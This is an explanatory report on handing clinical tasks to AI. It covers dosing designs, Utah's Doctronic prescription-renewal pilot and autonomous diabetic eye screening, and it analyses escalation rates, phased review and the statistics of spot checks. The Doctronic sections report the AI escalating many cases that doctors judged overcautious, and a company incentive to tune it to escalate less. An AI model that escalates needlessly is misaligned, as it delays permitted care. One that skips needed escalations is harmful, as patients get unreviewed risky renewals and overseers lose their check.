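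Medication is harder to adjust for heart failure than for uncomplicated high blood pressure. Patients need four classes of drug, and someone has to raise the doses over months while checking blood pressure, kidney function and other blood tests. Atman Health (2026) says that only about 1% of eligible patients in major registries were on target doses of at least three of the four. Rahul Deo, the company's chief medical officer, acknowledges that one wrong adjustment can send a patient to the emergency department with high potassium, kidney injury or an abnormal heart rhythm.

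Atman and UpDoc have both decided not to let a language model choose the dose. In Atman's design, the language model reads records and talks to patients, while fixed rules determine the clinical decisions. UpDoc's rules will check every action its AI proposes against approved protocols.

Fixed rules make dosing predictable, but the dose can still be wrong if the information they use is wrong. If a patient says "I'm a bit wobbly in the mornings" and the language model records no dizziness, the system will follow the rules correctly but calculate a dose that the patient shouldn't take. Testing the rules and the conversation separately would miss this kind of error, so teams need to test the whole system with real patients, including those who are vague, forgetful or hard of hearing.

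ADVOCATE has not yet produced evidence about patients. Atman plans to begin with a shadow study at one centre, in which the AI makes recommendations that do not affect care. After a year, it plans to apply to the FDA for permission to run a clinical study. Tempus has announced a prospective study at several centres. Kaiser Permanente's plans include randomised trials, which will be the most informative part if they compare an agent acting alone with the same agent supervised by a clinician.

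### The trial that would reach the next level

For blood pressure drugs, the evidence supports AI only up to Level 2, where a clinician approves each change, and even that evidence is limited. TASMIN-SR supports Level 3 for patients who follow a plan written by their GP, but those patients also used their own judgment. The insulin trials support Level 3 too, but insulin gives faster feedback than blood pressure drugs. No trial supports Level 4 for blood pressure drugs or insulin.

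PHTI's workshop discussed letting a company validate its dosing logic once, then show only that later products use the same logic. This could work for a fixed rule, but the language model that supplies the rule with facts would need new tests whenever it changed. PHTI's example would also let tools that start treatment independently rely on prospective monitoring with safety limits. Monitoring can reveal a sudden rise in harm, but without a comparison group it is hard to tell whether a patient fainted because of the AI or would have fainted anyway.

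A convincing trial would randomly assign patients to one of three groups. In the first, the AI would change doses within written limits. In the second, it would recommend the same changes, but a clinician would have to approve them. The third would get the best care available without AI, ideally from a pharmacist following an algorithm like the Brigham's. Comparing the first two groups would show what clinician approval adds, which no trial of blood pressure drugs has measured.

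The researchers should count how many patients reach their target and how long it takes, along with falls, fainting, kidney injuries, dangerous potassium levels and hospital admissions. Assessors who don't know which group a patient was in should decide whether a drug caused each harm. Follow-up should last at least a year, because many problems, such as new kidney disease, will appear only after the dose has settled.

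Such a trial would have to be large. TASMIN-SR needed 243 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 5 mmHg difference in blood pressure. Suppose 2% of patients have a serious drug-related injury each year when clinicians approve every change, and researchers want to rule out a rise to 3% when the AI acts alone. If the AI is in fact equally safe, they would need about 3,100 patients in each group for an 80% chance of doing so. The three groups would total more than 9,000 patients, about twice as many as NYU's whole blood pressure programme supports in a month, so several health systems would have to run the trial together.

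## Can escalation and spot checks replace review of every case?

A health system that stops reviewing every case could try to catch mistakes by having the AI escalate cases that need a person and having clinicians spot-check a sample of the rest. Utah's prescription pilots are the closest thing to a real test of this arrangement. In the first five months of the main pilot, the AI escalated between about 75% and 90% of the cases that reviewing doctors thought needed more information. Spot checks had not started, because doctors were still approving every renewal. Based on simple arithmetic, spot checks would probably find common errors quickly and rare ones very slowly.

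### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Suppose the patient with high blood pressure has reached the target on lisinopril and has run out of refills. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which officials and the company signed in October 2025, Doctronic's AI may renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug or change a dose. A renewal goes like this:

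1. The patient opens an account, acknowledges a notice that they are dealing with AI, and proves their identity through an outside verification service.
2. The patient photographs the old label or the pill bottle. The AI reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches.
3. The AI looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, an electronic network of prescription records. If it finds a different dose or schedule, it escalates the case to a doctor.
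4. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other drugs and supplements, recent illnesses and blood tests.
5. The AI applies clinical guidelines, then either approves the renewal or escalates it.
6. The pharmacy receives the approved renewal with a label showing that it came from an AI. The pharmacist can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point. If this patient now takes ibuprofen every day for a sore knee, the AI is most likely to find out from the question about other drugs. Surescripts is unlikely to help, because people usually buy ibuprofen without a prescription. The patient may not mention it either, because some people don't think of ibuprofen as a drug.

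The original drug list had 192 entries. Most were common treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, high cholesterol, asthma and depression, and a few were vitamins. The list excluded controlled substances but was still broader than the word "routine" suggests. It included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the steroid prednisone, and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats that can itself cause dangerous ones. It also included both lisinopril and ibuprofen, so the AI could have renewed one for a patient who was also taking the other if its interaction check failed.

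### When doctors stop checking every renewal

Published accounts disagree about how many renewals doctors must check before the AI can act alone. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, described a review of the first 250 patients. According to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review, doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication.

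The signed agreement sets the number at 250 patients across all drugs, but the state later changed this. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and only if the office approves.

| Phase | Cases covered | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 prescriptions in each medication group | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
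| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, after it reaches the pharmacy |
| 3 | Later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The change is an improvement because, under the original rule, the AI could have gained permission to renew apixaban after 250 renewals that were mostly for statins and antacids. The original list sorts drugs into nine classes. If the state's groups match them, doctors will check at least 2,250 renewals, 250 per class, before the AI can renew every listed drug on its own. Some groups would still be very mixed. The cardiovascular class has about 40 drugs, so its 250 renewals might include only one or two for some drugs.

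Accounts of phase 2 also differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company would sample 10% of cases in that phase. Under the agreement, doctors must review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients in phase 2, and sampling begins only in phase 3. The state's published list of contract changes doesn't relax this requirement, so the agreement should take precedence over the article.

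Phase 2 already crosses the delegation boundary, because a patient could take the tablets for days before a doctor looks at the case. But only phase 3 would test whether spot checks are enough. Doctronic was still in phase 1 when the state published its five-month results in May 2026. Its initial term ran out in October, and it needed a new decision from the state to continue. The office's FAQ mentions neither an extension nor a move to phase 2.

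### What the first five months showed

The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. When it recommended renewal, the first doctor to review the case agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, that doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor then reviewed the case. Either the first or second doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests.

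| Result | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| AI escalated the case | 280 |
| Doctor agreed with the escalation | 193 |
| Doctor considered it overcautious | 87 |

These figures give an estimate of how well the AI recognises cases that need a person. If the only cases it wrongly failed to escalate were the 22 in which neither doctor accepted its recommendation, it escalated 193 of the 215 cases that needed a person, or 90%. If the first doctor was right every time, it should also have escalated the 43 that only the second doctor approved, which lowers the rate to 193 of 258, or 75%. The headline agreement rates of 91% and 97% look more reassuring because they include the many easy cases in which nobody had doubts.

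Neither Fierce Healthcare's report nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If the AI recommended 100 renewals, 97% agreement would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 91% to 99%. With 1,000 renewals, the range would narrow to 96–98%.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, who may have wanted the pilot to succeed, and the state has since started an independent review. Second opinions could only raise the AI's approval rate, because a second doctor looked at a recommended renewal only if the first had objected. If second doctors had also read the 655 renewals that the first doctor approved, and objected to 9% of them, both doctors would have approved only 83% of the AI's recommendations.

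The AI and the doctors could also agree when both had missed a problem. This is a particular risk here because the doctors judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered.

The results also don't show what happened to patients afterwards. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate at most. The office had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. The lack of reported serious injuries is reassuring, but few people would have expected one with a small number of patients and a doctor approving every renewal.

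Doctronic's widely quoted figure of 99.2% is even weaker evidence about renewals. According to the company's proposal, it came from 500 urgent-care consultations and measured how often the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's. The leading diagnosis matched in only 81% of them. The 91% from Utah is lower, but it comes from renewals, the task Doctronic wants the AI to do.

### Tuning out the unnecessary escalations

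Escalated patients got a telehealth appointment with a human, according to an account of the state's data sheet that Human Progress republished. An unnecessary escalation takes up a doctor's time and delays the patient, but it is much less dangerous than missing a necessary one. The state's AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals.

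Tuning the AI to make fewer overcautious escalations will also remove some appropriate ones if it can't distinguish between the two. At the Utah rates, 10,000 requests would produce 868 overcautious escalations and 1,932 appropriate ones. If a new setting eliminated all 868 but also 5% of the appropriate ones, about 97 more patients would get a renewal that a doctor would have wanted to look into. Before allowing the change, a regulator should see how many escalations of each kind it would remove.

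The company also has a financial reason to escalate less. Doctronic charges $4 for each renewal, and patients in the pilots can talk to a doctor for free, so a patient who needs a doctor probably costs the company money. According to the state's FAQ, companies gain nothing under their agreements by escalating less. That may be true of the agreements' performance targets, but escalating less would probably still save the companies money.

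### Whether the AI needs the patient's record

Some clinical information will never come from a conversation. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considers whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's full EHR. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but an EHR may also show kidney tests, blood pressure trends, a recent pregnancy or a hospital discharge note saying that a doctor stopped one of those drugs last week.

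The officials compared three options. Under a strict rule, the AI could renew a drug only if Doctronic obtained the patient's record or the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment. Under a softer rule, Doctronic would recommend one of these steps and record the reason if the patient declined. The third option was to leave the pilot unchanged. The officials chose the softer rule.

Their best argument was that many patients get prescriptions renewed without anyone reading their full record. Pharmacists in Utah can already dispense an emergency refill of a drug on file, normally for up to 30 days, without the prescriber's authorisation. Telehealth doctors often treat patients whose earlier records they can't see. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict rule might exclude some of the people who most need another way to get their drugs.

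The memo acknowledges the weakness of these comparisons. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Old test results also matter most in treating long-term disease, because a doctor needs to know whether kidney function or blood pressure has changed since the last prescription.

The officials were less convincing when they argued that the drug list had already dealt with most of this risk. They described it as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but lisinopril, which does need it, was on the original list. The same memo then proposed laboratory tests for several other drugs on the list:

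- **Blood thinners and clopidogrel:** The AI would ask about bleeding, signs of stroke, new painkillers and planned procedures before each refill, and escalate any positive answer. The patient would also need current laboratory results, a doctor's visit at about 90 days and a doctor's review twice a year after that.
- **Steroids:** The AI could not renew short courses. Patients taking prednisone long-term would see a doctor at 60 days and then every three months.
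- **Chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug:** The patient would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at 90 days.

The memo also proposed removing flecainide, and the state has since removed both it and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets. The extra checks for blood thinners, steroids or chlorthalidone aren't on the state's published list of contract changes, so it is unclear whether they are in force.

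If they are, the result is a sensible compromise between reviewing every renewal and relying on the AI. A patient on apixaban would see a doctor at set intervals, and the AI would handle the refills in between. The more lenient rule is harder to defend for a patient on lisinopril who has had no blood test for two years. Strictly requiring that one test would protect the patient with much less burden than strictly requiring the whole record.

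### How much 250 clean cases can prove

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals in a medication group and find no serious errors. The AI may never make one, or it may make them too rarely for any to have appeared in this sample. If it made a serious error in 1.2% of renewals, the chance of finding none in 250 would be 0.988²⁵⁰, or about 5%. Statisticians therefore treat 1.2% as the highest rate reasonably compatible with the result.

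The usual shortcut is the rule of three: divide three by the number of clean cases. It gives these upper limits:

| Cases with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Errors in 10,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The calculation assumes that reviewers would recognise every serious error. If they catch only a third, finding none in 250 cases is compatible with a serious error rate of up to 3.6%. The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble the first 250. Early users of a new AI service may be younger or more comfortable with technology than later ones, and better at answering its questions.

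An upper limit of 1.2% may be acceptable for a drug such as an antacid, for which few errors would be serious. It's far too high for apixaban, since 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals could cause several people to bleed dangerously or have strokes. The state improved its original rule by counting each group separately, but requiring more cases from the riskier groups would improve it further.

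### How many errors a spot check would find

In phase 3, doctors would see all the escalated cases and a sample of the rest. At the rates from the first five months, 10,000 requests would produce 2,800 escalations and 7,200 AI renewals. A 10% sample of those renewals would add 720 reviews, so doctors would still look at 3,520 requests, or about a third of the total.

But suppose the AI makes one serious error in every 1,000 renewals. With 10% sampling, the first error would appear in the doctors' sample after an average of 10,000 renewals. By then the AI would have made about ten errors, nine of them in cases that nobody reviewed. There is a 37% chance that the sample from the first 10,000 renewals would contain no errors, and it would take about 30,000 renewals to reach a 95% chance of sampling at least one. These waiting times would double at the agreement's minimum of 5%, and would triple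 if reviewers recognised only a third of the errors they saw.

Spot checks work much better for common errors. If a fault affected 2% of renewals, a 10% sample of the next 1,000 would have an 87% chance of including at least one affected renewal. So a sample can reveal that the AI has become generally unreliable, but it is a poor way to find a rare interaction between two drugs.

Doctors could find more errors with the same effort by reviewing more of the cases where serious errors are most common. Suppose blood thinners account for 500 of 10,000 renewals but five of the ten serious errors. Reviewing all 500, plus a random 5% of the others, would take 975 reviews and include about five of the errors. A random 10% sample of all renewals would take 1,000 reviews and include about one. The 5% sample is still necessary because it could reveal serious errors with drugs that everyone had assumed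 were safe.

Reviewing a case afterward also protects patients only if somebody acts on the review quickly. A doctor who spots a dangerous prescription renewal within a day can phone the patient, but a monthly check may come after a 30-day supply has run out.

### The newer pilots and their thresholds

Utah has since approved four more pilots. The Utah Department of Commerce says the one with Legion Health is limited to maintenance psychiatric drugs, such as SSRIs for depression and anxiety. The state announced the other three on 5 October 2026, and Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) summarises them. August AI also renews existing prescriptions and checks for drug interactions, gaps in treatment and suicidal thoughts. Expect Fitness uses questionnaires to assign diagnoses and draft pelvic-floor exercise plans, which physical therapists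 review in the initial phase.

Nolla Health's AI goes furthest because it can start a treatment. It scores a patient's acne from five photographs of the face and chooses from a list of creams and gels. It is not allowed to prescribe oral drugs or to treat patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, told KPCW that acne was comparatively low risk. That seems right for creams, since a patient whose skin reacts badly can usually stop using them.

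At first, two doctors must approve each of Nolla's prescriptions before it goes to the pharmacy. Later, they review every prescription after it goes to the pharmacy, and eventually only a sample of at least 10%. To advance, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement between the AI and its reviewers, and no missed hard stops, the rules that require the AI to halt and pass the patient to a doctor.

According to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, the first stage would involve 100 patients and the next 400. Agreement in 95 of 100 cases is compatible with a true agreement rate of roughly 89% to 98%. An AI with a true rate of 93% would reach the 95% threshold in 100 cases about 29% of the time. With 400 cases, 95% agreement would narrow the range to about 92% to 97%. The state's FAQ refers to meeting the standard across "hundreds of cases", which would be a better test than 100.

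The requirement for no missed hard stops is a stricter test when more patients should have triggered one. If only 20 of the first 100 patients were ineligible and the AI stopped all 20, it could still be missing up to about 14% of ineligible patients. Testers could estimate the miss rate much better by trying the AI on several hundred invented patients, some of whom mention a pregnancy only in passing.

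*Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that state-approved evaluators will vet new proposals, and that independent auditors and academic organisations will review records of the AI's decisions and test its safeguards. This is another improvement because it reduces the state's dependence on companies' own doctors. But the auditors will receive records without patients' identities, so they can't use those records alone to find out whether a patient later went to hospital.

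The state's agreements with Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health may eventually help with this. The agreements set terms for data privacy and AI governance so that the two systems can test tools and report the results. A health system that treats the same patients in its own clinics and hospitals could follow them after a renewal much more easily than a company that deals with them through a website.

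### What monitoring needs besides spot checks

Complaints are the easiest additional signal to collect. Doctronic must tell patients how to complain to the state and must include complaints in its monthly reports. Patients will notice if the wrong drug arrives or the chatbot keeps misunderstanding them, but few will notice that nobody has checked their potassium.

Pharmacists can notice more than Doctronic's AI can. A commentator quoted in Drug Topics (2026), a pharmacy magazine, pointed out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, which the AI cannot do. The state plans to track how often pharmacists refer renewals to a doctor. A fall in referrals could mean that the AI had improved, or that busy pharmacists had begun to trust it and stopped checking its renewals.

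Doctronic also plans to have another language model check every conversation. This could catch rare errors that a 10% sample would miss, such as the AI moving on to the next question after a patient mentions black stools (a sign of bleeding). But both models may make the same mistake about a patient. The company should plant known errors in the conversations and publish how many the second model finds.

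Outcome data are the most important and the hardest to collect. The agreement requires Doctronic to report any harm it learns a renewal has caused. But a patient who bleeds while taking apixaban will probably go to an emergency department, where the staff may not know that an AI renewed the drug. Somebody therefore has to link renewals to hospital and pharmacy records and compare these patients with similar people who renewed the same drugs in the usual way. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) calls each agreement "a controlled test", but the Doctronic agreement doesn't provide for a comparison group.

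Finally, monitoring has to detect changes in the AI itself. Doctronic's proposal says the company will regularly update the AI and train it on clinical outcomes. But the review phases are based on the number of patients or prescriptions, regardless of software version, so a new model could be used under permission granted because of an older model's performance.

The state could require Doctronic to record which version handled each renewal and to return temporarily to full review after a major change, as with the dosing tool discussed earlier. If an update caused errors in 2% of renewals, full review of the next 250 would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one error. Reviewing a 10% sample of them would have about a 40% chance.

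## Does less supervision give patients more care?

More people with diabetes complete an eye exam when software reads the photographs on the spot, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the clinic. In a randomised trial, every young person assigned to an AI exam completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist. In adult clinics that installed the same software, the share of patients screened in a year rose from 46% to about 55%. Diabetic eye screening is the best available test of whether removing a human step widens access, because software in the United States has given results without a human reader since 2018.

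### From camera to referral

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults and often has no symptoms at first. American guidelines recommend an eye exam every year or two for most adults with diabetes. Usually a doctor refers the patient to an eye specialist, and the patient has to book and attend a second appointment.

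LumineticsCore, the first autonomous system that the FDA authorised, moves the exam to a clinic the patient is already visiting. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, describe how it works:

1. A member of staff photographs the fovea (the area of sharpest vision) and the optic nerve in each eye.
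2. The software checks the image quality and prompts the operator to retake poor pictures, for up to three attempts.
3. Within 60 seconds, the software reports that disease is present, that it is absent and the patient should return in 12 months, or that the images are unusable.
4. Staff explain the result and refer patients with disease or unusable images to an eye specialist.

No clinician authorises individual results, so reading the pictures has been delegated to the AI. People still take them and arrange the referral, and a specialist decides on treatment.

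The FDA based its decision on a trial of 900 primary care patients. The software detected 87.2% of those with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the software would find 87 of them, miss 13 and wrongly refer about 84 people without it. If only half of those 100 patients saw a specialist, 50 would go undetected even if the specialist never missed a case. The AI exam is therefore worth some loss of accuracy if it reaches people who would otherwise have no exam.

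Other systems vary widely. Researchers tested eight of them on 201,438 screening visits in London. The systems detected 83.7% to 98.7% of cases that needed referral, and raised false alarms in 4.3% to 61.4% of visits by people with no visible retinopathy. A clinic using the system with the most false alarms without human review would send about three in five of these people to a specialist, which could lengthen the wait for everyone else.

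### Where the 15% figure comes from

Testa told MedCity News that about 15% of eligible patients nationwide get screened and that full automation could bring the rate close to 100%. The 15% figure probably comes from Benoit, Swenor and colleagues (2019), *Eye Care Utilization Among Insured People With Diabetes in the U.S., 2010–2014*. They analysed insurance claims for 298,383 people under 65 with type 2 diabetes and no diagnosed retinopathy. Over the five years, only 15.3% had an exam at least every two years, and almost half had none.

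That figure is the share of patients who kept up with exams over five years, and the data are more than a decade old. Wolf and colleagues, like Testa, cite it as the national rate for 2018. The share of patients examined in any one year is much higher.

Three sources give annual rates of eye exams. *Eye Exam for Patients with Diabetes*, from NCQA, covers the health plans whose quality NCQA measures. *Disparities in Receipt of Eye Exams Among Medicare Part B Fee-for-Service Beneficiaries*, by Lundeen, Wittenborn and colleagues, covers people in traditional Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. The American Academy of Ophthalmology (2019) summarises a national survey.

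| Source | Patients | What it measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benoit and colleagues | Insured, under 65, type 2 diabetes, 2010–14 | No gap over two years, for five years | 15.3% |
| NCQA | Commercial and Medicaid plans, 2022 | Annual plan measure | 49–52% |
| Lundeen and colleagues | Traditional Medicare, 2017 | Exam that year | 54.1% |
| American Academy of Ophthalmology | Adults in a national survey, 2005–16 | Exam in the past 12 months | 63% |
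| NCQA | Medicare plans, 2022 | Annual plan measure | 69–72% |

A realistic starting point for Testa's claim is therefore between half and two-thirds of patients, which leaves much less room for improvement than 15% does.

England reached 82.7% with human readers. In 2017–18, its national programme screened 2.2 million people, with up to three trained graders assessing each person's photographs. The United States has no comparable national programme. England's results suggest that organising the screening matters more than whether people or software read the photographs, although software could make such a programme cheaper to run.

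### In a trial and in ordinary clinics

Wolf and colleagues ran a trial at two paediatric diabetes clinics in Baltimore in 2021 and 2022. They randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 to either an AI eye exam during their visit or a referral to an eye specialist with a scripted explanation of why the exam mattered. All 81 people in the AI group completed an exam. In the referral group, 18 of the 82 people the researchers could assess completed one within six months.

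Patients in the AI group had their exam at the visit when they joined the study, so a completion rate close to 100% was almost guaranteed. The trial compared an on-site exam with an appointment elsewhere. Taking the pictures in the clinic and having a person read them remotely might have achieved nearly the same rate, but the researchers did not test that. Because the FDA had not cleared the software for people this young, a retina specialist also checked every image.

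Results in ordinary adult care were more modest. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* (Huang, Channa and colleagues, 2024) compared primary care clinics at Johns Hopkins Medicine in 2019 and 2021, covering more than 17,000 patients with diabetes each year. In clinics that introduced the AI, the share of patients who had an eye exam that year rose from 46.1% to 54.5%. In the other clinics it stayed at about 40%. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the clinics with AI improved by 7.6 percentage points more than the others.

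In 2021, 45% of patients at clinics with an autonomous system went without an eye exam, though some clinics may have had the software for only part of the year and the pandemic disrupted care in both groups. *Five-year cost-effectiveness of AI for adult diabetic eye exams* (Ahmed, Abramoff and Lehmann, 2026) used a model in which AI roughly tripled screenings, but the actual increase at Johns Hopkins was less than a fifth. Michael Abramoff, who co-wrote that paper and both Johns Hopkins studies, is affiliated with Digital Diagnostics, which makes LumineticsCore.

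Few American patients have had the AI exam. Hutton (2024), in *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy*, reports on nearly five million patients with diabetes at 62 healthcare organisations. Clinics billed for AI exams at a rate of 58 per 100,000 patients in 2021 and 58.6 in 2023. Over the same period, remote imaging with human readers grew by 185%. Billing codes miss unbilled exams, but the comparison suggests that the need for a human reader did not keep most clinics from offering retinal photographs.

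Use may have grown since then. The maker of LumineticsCore reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system (*Artificial intelligence in retinal care*). A competitor, Aeye Health, has connected its portable exam to Epic's health record, so doctors can order the exam and see the result in the chart (Retinal Physician's *DR Screening Integrated Into Epic EMR*). Neither fact shows what share of patients now get an exam.

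### Whether patients go to the eye specialist

An exam prevents blindness only if patients with the disease get treatment. In the Baltimore trial, 25 young people had a positive result, and 16 of them (64%) saw an eye specialist within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the referral group, but those patients had not been told that they might have eye disease, and being told is a strong reason to make an appointment. The specialist's review of the images also implies that only about 10 of the 25 had the disease, so about 15 of the results were false positives.

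A randomised trial in Rwanda is a better test of removing the human reader, because every patient had already had their eyes photographed. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* reports on 275 patients whom the AI had marked for referral. Half received the result immediately, and the others waited for a human to grade the photographs. In the immediate group, 51.5% attended the referral, compared with 39.6% of those who waited. Immediate results therefore got about one more patient in eight to a specialist, though nearly half of that group still did not go.

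The newest American evidence is similar. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, published in March 2026, followed 3,745 adults whom clinics at Johns Hopkins had referred to its eye institute. Patients referred after an AI exam were more likely to attend than those referred by a clinician, according to The Ophthalmologist's *AI Boosts Diabetic Eye Care Access* (2026). The study was not randomised, and patients who have just seen a positive result differ from those whose doctor has recommended a routine check.

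Two reviews have pooled studies of this kind. Rahmati, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, report an odds ratio of 1.89 in favour of AI. That number is hard to trust because it is lower than their separate estimates for adults (2.75) and young people (11.06), and a combined estimate should normally fall between the two. They also pooled attendance at screening with attendance at a specialist.

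*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* looked only at referrals and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend after AI-assisted screening, though the plausible range was wide, from 1.18 to 3.03. The effect was largest where health systems had switched from referring everyone to referring only patients with signs of disease. Four of the six studies also used the immediate result to encourage patients to attend, so the increase was only partly due to the software.

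### What specialists did with the time

Sending fewer healthy patients to specialists could free appointments for people who need treatment. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) tested this at an eye clinic in Bangladesh with three specialists and more patients than they could see. The researchers gave 993 patients with diabetes an AI exam and randomly assigned each of 105 clinic days to use the results or not. On days that used them, patients with a clear result could go home without seeing a specialist.

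On AI days the clinic completed 1.59 visits by patients with diabetes per specialist hour, 40% more than the 1.14 it completed on other days. The specialists saw about 1.12 patients with diabetes an hour on both kinds of day (858 in 763 hours on AI days and 920 in 819 hours on other days), so the whole gain came from the 331 patients whom the AI cleared.

Those 331 people benefited from getting an answer without waiting for a specialist. But the clinic did not schedule more eye treatments on AI days, averaging 0.61 a day compared with 0.70 on other days. The trial was too small to rule out a modest increase. Patients who still needed a specialist after the AI exam had more complex problems, so specialists may have spent their time on people who needed it more. None of these studies measured whether patients kept more of their sight.

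### Calls for readings, and the work left for staff

AI can also widen access without making a clinical decision. Emory Healthcare, in Atlanta, used an AI voice agent to phone 2,000 people with high blood pressure, most of them 65 or older. The agent asked patients to report a recent reading or take one during the call. A nurse or medical assistant took over if a reading was out of range or the patient reported symptoms such as dizziness or chest pain. In preliminary results presented at an American Heart Association meeting in September 2025, the agent reached 85% of the patients. Of those, 67% completed the call and 60% took a valid reading.

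Emory estimated that each reading cost 88.7% less than one obtained by a nurse. The study had no control group, so it cannot show how many patients would have given a reading to a human caller, or whether the call lowered their blood pressure. Still, missing readings were one of the main problems in NYU's programme, and Emory's agent called patients to collect readings while leaving the dose to a clinician.

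For *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (October 2026), researchers in Germany interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses about AI agents. Both groups expected less paperwork but also new work correcting mistakes and handling difficult cases, which the researchers call "second-order workload". One nurse said that the work shifts rather than goes away.

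Several participants worried that watching many automated processes at once would break up their attention. They thought an unreliable system could use up all the time it saved, as checking AI-drafted messages can. These were mostly predictions about tools they did not yet use, and as volunteers they may have had stronger opinions than their colleagues. In the Bangladesh clinic, nobody had to review the AI's clear results before patients left, so there was less of this monitoring and checking.

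### Which step loses the most patients

A rough calculation can show the steps at which eye screening fails to get patients to a specialist. It starts with 100 patients who have retinopathy and assumes that 54.5% have an exam, as in the Johns Hopkins clinics with AI. It also assumes that the exam detects 87.2% of cases, as in the FDA trial, and that 64% of patients with a positive result see a specialist, as in Baltimore. These rates come from different groups of patients, so the results are only illustrative.

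| Scenario | Examined | Detected | Seen by a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates as above | 55 | 48 | 30 |
| The exam misses no cases | 55 | 55 | 35 |
| Every patient with a positive result attends | 55 | 48 | 48 |
| Every patient has an exam | 100 | 87 | 56 |

Examining everyone would bring 26 more patients to a specialist, while perfect accuracy would bring only five more. Removing the human reader increases the number of patients examined if it lets a clinic offer exams it could not otherwise provide. It also helps more patients attend their specialist appointment, by giving them the result before they leave. A clinic gets neither benefit if it has the software but does not photograph its patients.

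Testa blames the manual steps of ordering the test, interpreting it and making the referral. Software can interpret the test, and a clinic could have staff photograph every patient who is due without waiting for a doctor's order. An automatic referral can reach the specialist's office in seconds, but the patient still needs an appointment, a way to get there and often someone to pay for it.

Patients with Medicaid have more trouble getting eye appointments than those with private insurance, and in rural areas they may have to travel a long way, according to *Social Determinants of Health and Impact on Screening, Prevalence, and Management*. Only a fifth of federally funded community health centres have an eye care professional on site. Physician's Weekly reports that people with diabetes who did not seek eye care most often said they saw no need for it, while about a third gave cost or lack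 of insurance as their main reason. An exam during an ordinary visit could help reach those who see no need, since nobody would have to persuade them to make a separate trip.

More screening can also overload specialists. Retinal Physician argues that health systems should have enough treatment capacity before they screen, because finding disease that nobody can treat in time does patients little good. Before buying a camera, a clinic could check how long a patient with a positive result would wait for treatment.

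### Who gains and who may be left out

At Johns Hopkins, some of the patients with the poorest access gained the most. In the clinics that introduced AI, the share of patients who had an eye exam rose from 45.5% to 57.4% among Black patients, from 30.2% to 43.8% among Medicaid patients, and from 45.7% to 51.0% among white patients. In the national billing data, almost half of the patients who had an AI exam were Black, compared with about a quarter of those who had other kinds of eye imaging.

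The rate barely changed for Asian patients, who started at 61%, or for non-English speakers, who started at 45.5%. There were few non-English speakers, so their true gain could have been larger. Huang and colleagues suggest that distrust of AI might explain the uneven results, but they did not test this. A clinic could start by giving the explanation and the result in the patient's own language.

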